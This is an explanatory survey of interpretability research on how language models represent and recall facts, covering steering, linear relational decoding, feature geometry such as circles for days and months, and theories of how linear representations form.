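Successful steering proves that a direction can influence the model's output, but the model may not normally use the direction that way. Researchers often treat steering as a test of whether a model uses a feature, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes it this way.

Suppose a later neuron makes the word "bridge" more likely, and its output is max(0, h · d − 20), where h · d is the feature's reading. In ordinary text, the reading never exceeds 10, so the neuron is always off. If researchers clamp the feature to 100, the neuron's output jumps to 80 and the model talks about bridges. Steering therefore works even though the feature has no effect through this neuron in ordinary use.

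To learn how a model normally uses a feature, researchers have to study the model within its normal range. They can ablate the feature where it is naturally active, as Hoang and colleagues did, or estimate how much it contributes to a particular answer. Templeton and colleagues estimated that the addition feature was among the ten largest contributors when the model worked through code that used an addition function. Swapping one concept for another, such as Texas for California, is also a stricter test than amplifying a feature, because the swap has to produce one particular new answer.

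A successful intervention doesn't prove that the feature's label is complete, either. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model also mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. A mention of a bridge is therefore consistent with at least two labels. To choose between them, researchers would need prompts for which the labels predict different answers. For a question about how to cross a city, for example, one label might predict a famous landmark and the other a subway.

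Successful steering also doesn't show that a dictionary has divided the model's activations correctly. Korznikov and colleagues found that their restricted autoencoders worked about as well as normal ones for making targeted edits. Many different directions can apparently change an output in the same way, including some that poorly describe what the model has learned.

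## How does a language model work out which country a city is in?

A language model that reads "Paris is located in the country of" should predict "France". To do so, it has to combine the subject (Paris) with the relation (the country a place is in) to get the object (France). The subject and the relation are at different token positions, and the model has to predict the answer at the last position.

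These models also read in one direction, so the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector at "Paris" would be the same if the rest of the sentence were a question about the city's river or its mayor. If the model retrieves facts about Paris at that position, it does so before it reaches the question.

### Three steps to "France"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, recall facts like this one. It uses about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly.

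They began by cutting the links through which attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several "heads". A head gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds this sum to the residual stream:

a₁Mx₁ + a₂Mx₂ + a₃Mx₃ + …

Here xᵢ is the vector at position i, aᵢ is its weight, and M is a matrix that training has fixed. Cutting a link sets one weight to zero, and the others grow so that the weights still sum to 1. If the weights on "Paris", "country" and "of" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, cutting the link to "Paris" changes them to 0, 0.67 and 0.33.

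Geva and colleagues cut links to the last position in a few neighboring layers at a time. Cutting the links from the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Cutting the links from the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last position receives the relation first and then the information about the subject.

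To see what the subject's vector contains by then, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the highest-scoring tokens included "Indonesia", "Jakarta" and "Palace", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, this share rose layer by layer to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's input vectors, it was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

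Most of this enrichment comes from the early MLP layers. When the researchers removed the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position in GPT-2 XL, the share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they removed the output of attention layers. The measure is imprecise, since a word can appear in an article about Sukarno without expressing a fact about him, but the difference is large.

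In the last step, the model picks out the attribute that the relation specifies. In 68% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose highest-scoring token was the model's final answer. Cutting the attention links to the subject reduced this share to 30%. Attention did more than copy the top-ranked token from the subject's vector, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average. In 30% of these cases, a single head's weights already linked the subject to the answer. The early MLP layers and the later attention heads therefore both hold part of the model's knowledge.

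This account covers about two-thirds of the prompts, and both models are old. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers play a key role in recalling facts in GPT-type models, while models built like Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention. So where a model stores the link between Paris and France may depend on its design.

### One matrix for each relation

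Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the path from subject to answer, which runs through many nonlinear layers, comes down to a simple formula:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in an early or middle layer, and o is the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token. The matrix W and the vector b depend on the relation but not on the subject. The arithmetic behind Paris − France + Italy is the special case in which W leaves the vector unchanged and b is the offset.

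Hernandez and colleagues got W from the model's own derivatives, the same kind of table that the Jacobian lens uses. Suppose that s has three entries and o has only two, the scores for "France" and "Italy". For Paris, s = (3, 2, 4) and o = (6, 2). We then nudge each entry of s in turn:

- Adding 0.01 to the first entry raises both scores by 0.01.
- Adding 0.01 to the second raises "France" by 0.01 and lowers "Italy" by 0.01.
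- Adding 0.01 to the third changes nothing.

The rows of W are therefore (1, 1, 0) for "France" and (1, −1, 0) for "Italy". This gives Ws = (5, 1), so b = (6, 2) − (5, 1) = (1, 1). For a new city, Lyon, with s = (2, 1, 1), the formula gives (3, 1) + (1, 1) = (4, 2), so the answer is "France". The third entry of s might hold the city's size, which W multiplies by zero but another relation's matrix could use.

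The researchers averaged W and b over eight examples of each relation. Derivatives are useful because W is so large. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, W has 2.56 million entries. Eight answers supply only 12,800 numbers, but the derivatives at a single example give every entry. Ordinary regression on eight examples did worse. But the averaged derivatives underestimated how quickly the output changes, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

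They tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, and scored only facts that the model got right. "Faithfulness" is how often the formula predicts the same first token as the full model for new subjects. For the second test, they used W in reverse to calculate a change to s that should make the model give another subject's answer. They then counted how often that answer became the model's top prediction. The ranges below are for GPT-J and cover different wordings of the prompt.

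| Relation | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Country to capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

The formula agreed with the model on most subjects for 48% of the relations, but it failed for others. For example, GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for a single linear step to cover.

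The result for capitals is more impressive than it looks because no two countries in the data share a capital, so the right answer for a test country was never among the eight examples. A classifier trained to choose between those eight capitals would have scored zero. But the data set is small, with 24 pairs of country and capital and 27 pairs of city and country. When eight countries are used for fitting, each of the 16 left for testing accounts for about 6 percentage points of accuracy, although the researchers averaged over 24 random choices of examples.

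Adding an offset without a matrix was clearly less faithful, so the simple view of relations as offsets between word vectors doesn't carry over to a transformer's layers. Applying the formula to the subject's input vector also worked badly, as we would expect if the early layers add most of the facts about the subject.

The formula can also recover a fact that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and left the last repetition unfinished. GPT-J completed it with the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the formula to the vector at the last mention of the subject, such as "England", the top token was the true answer 54% of the time.

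*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on many more examples of each relation than earlier work had used, for subjects such as people, companies and buildings. In three of its models, the maps ranked the correct answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Some of the earlier failures may have come from having too few examples. But a map trained this way is a probe, so it shows only that the answer can be decoded.

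Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that the fit depends largely on the subject. They trained a linear readout to predict how the model Olmo-3-7B completes the phrase "is known for" after a name, then checked how highly it ranked the answers to other questions. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of Hernandez and colleagues' formula. Scores were at the ceiling for countries and their capitals, and near zero for people and their fathers. This makes sense if a model adds the capital to a country's vector whatever the question, but rarely adds the father's name to a person's vector.

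### "Located in France" as a single direction

W covers every country at once. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) used it to find a separate direction for each country, such as "located in country: France". They started with the output vector for French cities, subtracted b and ran the matrix backwards:

v = W†(o − b)

W† is a pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest s that would produce a given output. (With real models, both groups of researchers kept only the strongest patterns in W, because inverting the weak ones mostly amplifies noise.)

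In the invented example, o − b for France is (5, 1), and running W backwards gives (3, 2, 0). For Italy, it is (1, 5), which gives (3, −2, 0). Scaled to length 1, the two directions are

located in France: (0.83, 0.55, 0)

located in Italy: (0.83, −0.55, 0)

The dot products for Lyon are 2.2 for France and 1.1 for Italy, so the method classifies it correctly. To move Paris to Italy, we can subtract three times the French direction and add three times the Italian one. This changes (3, 2, 4) to (3, −1.33, 4), and the formula then gives 2.7 for "France" and 5.3 for "Italy". The third entry stays at 4, so the edit doesn't change the city's size.

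A simpler way to get a direction for France is to average the vectors of French cities, which here gives (2.5, 1.5, 2.5). This average includes the irrelevant third entry, so a large Italian city could also score highly. Chanin and colleagues compared both methods with a trained linear classifier, using Hernandez and colleagues' data and averaging the scores over many relations. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

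| Method | Correct classifications | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Running the matrix backwards | 81% | 78% |
| Trained linear classifier | 73% | 69% |
| Averaging | 70% | 55% |

They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more likely than the old one, which is a more lenient test than the one Hernandez and colleagues used. They also edited the subject's vector at every layer, because later positions could otherwise read the original city from the layers before the edit.

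Each direction combines a relation with one particular answer, so the direction for "located in France" doesn't contain a general concept of being located in a country. Capitals had to be left out because a direction for "has the capital Paris" fits only one country, which leaves no other country to test it on. The matrix can handle capitals because it represents the relation itself.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

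Some questions need more than one fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

To find out, they built a graph of the features involved, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It works in several steps:

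1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate what the MLP layers compute. This one had 30 million features, which took the place of the MLP neurons.
2. Run the prompt through the original model and copy its attention weights, treating them as fixed.
3. Add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLP layers.
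4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. Because the attention weights are fixed, this is the feature's activation times the strength of the connection. For example, an activation of 5 and a connection of 0.4 contribute 2.
5. Remove the small contributions and group features with similar meanings by hand.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both paths led to features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas, so the model appears to use both reasoning and memory.

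The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

In the most convincing test, researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a version of the prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although neither the prompt nor the inserted features referred to that city. If Claude had relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have produced the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required activating the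 inserted features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this computation.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also compared features between the Dallas and Oakland prompts, among other tests. When the city changed, 64% of early features carried over, while later features that make a particular word more likely were more specialized. This is consistent with the prompts sharing their first steps and diverging near the answer.

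The graph can't show why the last position takes information from "Dallas" rather than from another word, because the attention weights are copied from the original run. The error nodes have no interpretation. The graph shows that Dallas features activate Texas features, but it gives less detail than Geva and colleagues do about how a single fact is recalled. The labels are also rough. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about the state's law and government, which matters little here.

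Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. They also cite other studies in which models did not always take the intermediate step. The Dallas experiment therefore shows that a model can take this step, but not how often it does.

### Is there a map?

A model could store the fact that Paris is in France without representing where either is on a map. To test whether a model represents location, researchers train probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from the model's activation vector for that place.

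Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, did this for 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories, using word2vec, GPT-2 and two other early language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They put each name into simple sentences such as "She moved to X". The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometers. That is about accurate enough to identify the continent but far too inaccurate to identify the country, since most French cities, for example, are within a few hundred kilometers of the middle of France.

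The vectors still contained some geographic information. A linear probe predicted cities' coordinates with 36% to 56% less error than when the researchers shuffled the coordinates. Another probe predicted whether two countries share a border with 81% to 87% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Cities in the same country also had more similar vectors. In word2vec, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for cities in the same country and 0.24 for cities in different countries, but in GPT-2 the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. The newer models did little or no better than word2vec, so much of this information probably comes from which names appear in similar texts.

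Larger models gave a more favorable result. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places through Llama 2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. If each row of A is one place's activation and the matching row of Y holds its coordinates, the probe W minimizes

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

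The second term keeps the weights small, which stops the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The place names came from the whole world, the United States and New York City. According to the summary in *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), a comparison with nonlinear probes supported the view that the models represent location linearly.

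A probe can predict coordinates well even if the model has no map. If the activations encode "located in France", the probe can learn to output the coordinates of the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also tested their probes on blocks of places left out of training. This test is harder because a probe that has learned only where each country in its training data lies can't locate a country that was left out.

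The model's internal map may be curved. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curved surfaces to Llama 2's activations for 17,381 of the American places in the same data, instead of assuming that latitude and longitude each have one direction.

None of these probes shows that a model uses coordinates when it names a city's country. The model could answer from a stored link between Paris and France and use coordinates only for other questions, such as which of two cities is further north.

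### Which feature plays which role?

We might not know what a sentence means even if we could list every feature active in it. "Anna lives in Paris and Ben lives in Rome" activates the features for Anna, Ben, Paris and Rome, but they would be equally active if Anna lived in Rome and Ben in Paris. Adding up their directions gives the same vector in both cases.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a basic limit of treating activations as sums of features, which is that a sum doesn't specify how the features are related. Adding a direction for the relation doesn't solve this, because a sum of "Paris", "France" and "capital" doesn't specify which place is the capital of which. A model may have already learned that Paris is the capital of France, but it can't have learned where Anna lives before reading the sentence about her.

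One solution is to use a different matrix for each role. Let Paris be (1, 0, 0, 0) and France be (0, 1, 0, 0). The city's vector stays as it is, and a matrix B moves the first two entries of the country's vector to the last two places:

Paris in France: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

France in Paris: (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

Without B, both would be (1, 1, 0, 0). A later layer can check whether France is the country by taking the dot product with (0, 0, 0, 1), which gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Attention could do something similar, because each head multiplies the vectors it moves by its own matrix.

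This would make features harder to interpret. "France" would have two directions at right angles, one for each role, and a sparse autoencoder would list them as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features. Steering with one of them might fail because the model was using the other. In the Dallas graph, the features for "capital" and for saying a capital may be one idea in two roles. Finding a single matrix that turns many features into their echoes would be much stronger evidence, and Wattenberg and Viégas propose testing for one.

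A transformer can also distinguish roles by leaving information at different token positions and marking which positions belong together. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss evidence from Feng and Steinhardt that some models mark them with a kind of tag. The vectors at "Anna" and "Paris" would contain one tag, and those at "Ben" and "Rome" another. The tags could be arbitrary as long as they differ, so the tag that links Anna to Paris might link a cat to a sofa in another text. A dictionary of features could easily miss them because a tag has no fixed meaning across texts.

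Wattenberg and Viégas stress that much of their argument is conjecture based on idealized cases. Later experiments suggest that real models combine several solutions. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how models retrieve linked items from a text, using ten tasks and nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. Earlier work had suggested that models do this by position. If a text paired people with the cities they live in, a model asked who lives in Paris would find that Paris was in the first pair and return the name from that pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that position works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models rely more on two other signals. One finds the name through the word it was paired with, and the other points directly to the name.

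## Is a concept always one direction, and why does training produce it?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction and adds the directions together. A list of directions leaves out how concepts are related, for example, that cats are mammals or that Sunday comes just before Monday. Researchers have looked for these relations in the angles between directions and found some concepts that need more than one direction.

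### Animals, mammals and cats

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with that token's vector. Adding a direction for "animal" to the final vector should make animal words more likely without favoring cats over dogs or mammals over birds, so the direction must have the same dot product with every animal word's vector. Park and colleagues chose the origin so that the direction's dot product with every other word's vector is zero, and set the direction's length so that its dot product with each animal word's vector equals that length squared.

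These invented vectors meet the conditions, if "cat", "dog" and "bird" are the only animal words:

animal: (3, 0, 0)

mammal: (3, 4, 0)

bird: (3, −2.25, 0)

cat: (3, 4, 5)

dog: (3, 4, −5)

The dot product of "animal" with each of the three words is 9. The dot product of "mammal" is 25 with "cat" and "dog" and 0 with "bird". The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 4, 0), which is at right angles to "animal". The step from "mammal" to "cat" is (0, 0, 5), which is at right angles to "mammal". Each finer distinction therefore uses a new dimension. Cat, dog and bird are the corners of a triangle, with "mammal" on the edge between cat and dog. With more categories, the shape is a polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions). For example, mammal, bird, reptile and fish would form a tetrahedron.

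Park and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. The right angles appeared as predicted. But angles depend on the choice of coordinates, and a model's probabilities don't determine that choice. Stretching the token vectors and shrinking the final vectors to match leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues used a whitening step, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary spreads out equally in all directions.

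*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening produces right angles almost everywhere. With the same code, the directions for "joy" and "sadness" came out nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random objects did too, and the pattern also appeared with untrained token vectors. Even random directions are nearly at right angles in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

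The invented vectors have the same problem, since "cat", "dog" and "bird" are all at right angles to one another. A nonsense category of cats and birds would have the vector (3, −0.88, 1.10). Its dot product is about 11 with "cat" and "bird" and 0 with "dog", and the step from "animal" to this category is also at right angles to "animal". The right angles are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the hierarchy.

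Another of Park and colleagues' results is more convincing. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest. For most categories, the left-out words' dot products with the vector were close to the predicted value, and those of random words were near zero. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the token vectors among the words. There is no reason to expect a nonsense category to pass this test, because its left-out words have nothing in common with the words used to estimate the vector.

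The method covers only the last step and only concepts that single tokens can name. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to earlier layers and to names such as "Babe Ruth", which belongs under "baseball player". It builds on the technique of running a relation's matrix backwards to find a direction.

### Related meanings, related directions

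Without whitening, the angles between directions can be informative. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared their 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. When two axes had a high cosine similarity in the model, people's ratings of words on those axes also tended to be correlated.

People's ratings on such scales mostly reduce to three dimensions, which psychologists describe as good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. The models' 32 axes are partly compressed in the same way. If the axes were all at right angles to each other and equally long, three dimensions could explain at most 9.4% of their variance. The top three explained more than 45% in a Llama model with 3 billion weights and more than 33% in one with 70 billion.

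Because of this overlap, steering a word along one scale also moves it along others. If beautiful–ugly and soft–hard have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of "beautiful" to the vector for "piano" also moves it 2 units toward "soft". Kozlowski and Boutyline steered words this way and prompted the model to choose which of two opposites it associated with each word. The side effects on other scales were roughly proportional to the cosine similarity. They were smaller in the larger model, but so were the intended effects.

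### Days on a circle

All of these concepts still have one direction each. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two directions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude could be reducible because the two could vary independently, and so could a feature for dog breeds, if each breed had its own direction and only one was active at a time.

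To find candidates, they grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity and examined what each group represented together. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

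If Monday is at (1, 0), equal steps around a circle put the other days at

Tuesday: (0.62, 0.78)

Wednesday: (−0.22, 0.97)

Thursday: (−0.90, 0.43)

and so on to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, whereas on a straight line from Monday to Sunday they would be at opposite ends. Mistral also placed times between the days. "Very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday.

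To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of the 144 about months. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. A model can therefore have the circles without being able to do the task.

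They then trained a probe to read a day's position on the circle from the activation at the day's name. In a prompt about Monday, they changed that position to Thursday's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. They also tried positions where no day lies, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which can't be determined from either coordinate alone.

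### Six months after August

Engels and colleagues' test shows that later layers read the day or month from the circle. They concluded that the circle is the basic unit of computation in these tasks. A model could, for example, find the month six months after August by starting at August and turning halfway around the circle. But the test doesn't show that models do the arithmetic this way, because the layers could read the day or month from the circle and then use some other method.

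Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months, but works out "six months after August" another way, by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. They found the part of the activation that carries the sum and copied it from prompts about months into ordinary addition prompts. Copying it from "six months after August" made the model answer 14. Across all prompts, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but copying them produced different numbers. Conversely, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months produced "February".

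Llama does use circles for the addition, but their periods follow the decimal system (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). On the circle with a period of 10, 14 has the same position as 4 and 24. On the circle with a period of 2, all even numbers have the same position. The positions on several circles together identify the number.

In one layer, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, perform most of this computation. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The circle of months for the answer became readable at the last token only several layers after this one.

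So the circle represents which month the question is about, and the model computes the sum elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and did not test questions that count backwards, so other models might still compute the sum by rotating around the circle.

### How a dictionary cuts up a curve

Someone who reads a sparse autoencoder's features one by one can miss a circle. The autoencoder could represent Tuesday with two directions, one along each axis of the circle, at strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, but the sparsity penalty would be 1.40. With a separate direction for Tuesday, the penalty is only 1. Training therefore tends to produce many directions around the circle, as Engels and colleagues point out. Each might have a good label, such as "Tuesday", but the labels would not show that the seven features form a circle or that Tuesday comes after Monday.

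*Inside BSF* (2026), an article about work at Goodfire, gives an example from vision. An autoencoder may have one feature for a curve at 10 degrees and another for one at 20 degrees, when the underlying concept is a curve that can rotate. A Goodfire researcher told the article's author that features for temperature, years and colors "shatter" in the same way. This causes some of the feature splitting that researchers see in larger dictionaries.

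Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (May 2026) describes three ways that straight directions can represent a curved shape, and argues that what the directions mean becomes clear only when researchers look at them together. Engels and colleagues did this by grouping directions, and found circles. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

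Curves also matter for steering. A straight path from Monday to Thursday passes through (0.05, 0.22), close to the center of the circle, where there are no days. A path around the edge passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* (2026), an overview of the company's research, reports that steering along curves changes a model's behavior more cleanly than adding a straight vector. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent replications would be useful.

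### Why predicting the next token favors directions

The training task doesn't require a model to represent concepts as directions. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use a simplified model of text to try to explain why directions appear anyway. In this model, each text has underlying concepts, such as "royal" and "female", that are either on or off. The context settles some of them, and the next token reveals them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles "royal" but leaves "female" open, so the next token might be "king" or "queen".

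A language model turns the context x into a vector f(x) and gives each token y a vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)). Dividing the probabilities of two tokens and taking the logarithm gives

log [p(queen) / p(king)] = f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king))

The argument then uses these assumptions:

1. Each combination of concepts has its own token. This guarantees pairs of tokens, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", that differ in only one concept.
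2. A context affects the next token only through the concepts it settles. This lets Jiang and colleagues treat all contexts that leave "female" open as one group.
3. In every context in that group, the model has learned the same odds of female to male for every such pair. The left-hand side of the equation is then one constant.

Queen − king and woman − man therefore have the same dot product with every context vector in the group. The two differences must be identical within the space those vectors span, so "female" has one direction there. Analogies in word vectors have a similar explanation, which uses neighboring words instead of contexts.

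The third assumption is the strongest. It holds for the true probabilities if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues concede that requiring a model to satisfy it in every context is demanding. For example, after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the model would also have to get the odds of "woman" to "man" right, though neither word fits.

The argument doesn't cover contexts that settle the concept. If the text has already said that the ruler is female, the probability of "king" should be zero, and zero has no logarithm. Here Jiang and colleagues rely on how gradient descent, the usual training method, behaves. Let Δ be the step from the male to the female token in some pair, f₁ a context that settles on female and f₀ one that settles on male. They simplify this part of the training loss to

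e^(−Δ·f₁) + e^(Δ·f₀)

No finite Δ makes this zero, so training keeps lengthening Δ. They also assume that the context vectors stay fixed. The direction in which Δ grows then depends only on f₁ and f₀, which are the same for every pair.

For example, let f₁ be (1, 0) and f₀ be (−1, 0). Suppose Δ starts at (0, 1) for king and queen and at (0, −1) for man and woman, so the two steps point in opposite directions. Training changes only the first entry. When that entry reaches 5, the steps are (5, 1) and (5, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.92. When it reaches 10, the similarity is 0.98, but reaching 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5 because the loss flattens out. The similarity approaches 1 without reaching it.

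Neither argument depends on attention or any other part of a transformer, so linear representations should appear in other designs trained on the same task. Jiang and colleagues found linear representations in simulations even when they chose the dependencies between concepts at random. They also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in Llama 2.

### How a direction forms during training

Jiang and colleagues describe where training ends up if it goes on forever. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out the path it takes in a simpler case, a network without nonlinear steps that learns about objects with two properties. An object is a square (s = 1) or a circle (s = −1), and red (c = 1) or blue (c = −1). Apart from a constant, its average activation is

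s·u + c·v + s·c·w

Here u is the contribution of shape, v is that of color, and w is an interaction between them. The step from circle to square is 2(u + w) for red objects and 2(u − w) for blue ones. If u and w are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two steps is

alignment = (‖u‖² − ‖w‖²) / (‖u‖² + ‖w‖²)

Shape has a single direction only if w is zero. The alignment also predicts whether a shape probe trained on red objects will work on blue ones.

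Let a be the squared length of u or w, in suitable units. Yang and colleagues show that it grows at a rate proportional to

p · a / (1 + a)²

where p is the strength of that contribution in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce. While a is small, growth is exponential, and the contribution with the largest p pulls ahead. Later, growth slows and the others catch up. The next table applies their exact solution to a case in which p is four times as large for shape as for the interaction.

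| Shape, ‖u‖² | Interaction, ‖w‖² | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.34 |

The network almost forms a single direction for shape and then partly loses it. The alignment eventually settles at 1/3 because a becomes proportional to the square root of p. If both contributions had started at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the alignment would have peaked at only about 0.65, since shape would have had less time to outgrow the other contribution.

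Karkada and colleagues derived a similar order for word vectors, where the strongest patterns also come first. The end point differs from Jiang and colleagues' prediction of perfect alignment. In Yang and colleagues' theory, perfect alignment requires the interaction to be missing from either the inputs or the targets, as it is when the labels give shape and color separately. Text fits this condition less well, because the words that follow "queen" and "king" differ in ways that the words after "woman" and "man" don't, for example in writing about chess or bees.

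Yang and colleagues also found that alignment improves with more layers and that common nonlinear steps weaken it. In an image network they trained on colored shapes, alignment did not rise steadily and leveled off well below 1. In Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's image model DINOv3, removing nonlinear steps improved alignment and how well probes carried over to new cases. This supports the theory outside its simplest setting, though the exact solution assumes two properties with two values each, a symmetrical data set, and an output layer that is always perfectly adjusted to the rest of the network.

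### Where real text departs from the theory

Several of Jiang and colleagues' assumptions are false of real text. Many concepts, such as temperature, age and the day of the week, have more than two values. Tokens do not correspond one-to-one to combinations of concepts, because "bank" has several meanings, "couch" and "sofa" share one, and many combinations have no word. The next token can also depend on the exact wording of the context as well as its concepts, as when a model copies an unusual surname from earlier in a document.

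Concepts are not independent either. A text that mentions a crown is more likely to mention a palace, and one that mentions January is more likely to mention February than June. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the steps for one concept lie in a space with few dimensions, so the theory allows concepts that need more than one direction.

The statistics of text can also explain circles. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The table of co-occurrences then has two patterns that rise and fall once over the twelve months, a sine and a cosine, which are the two coordinates of a circle. If nearby months occur together most often, this pair is typically among the strongest patterns, so a model would learn it early in training. Feucht and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that trace such shapes to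 the training data. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a similar explanation for hierarchies.

### Does a circle refute the linear hypothesis?

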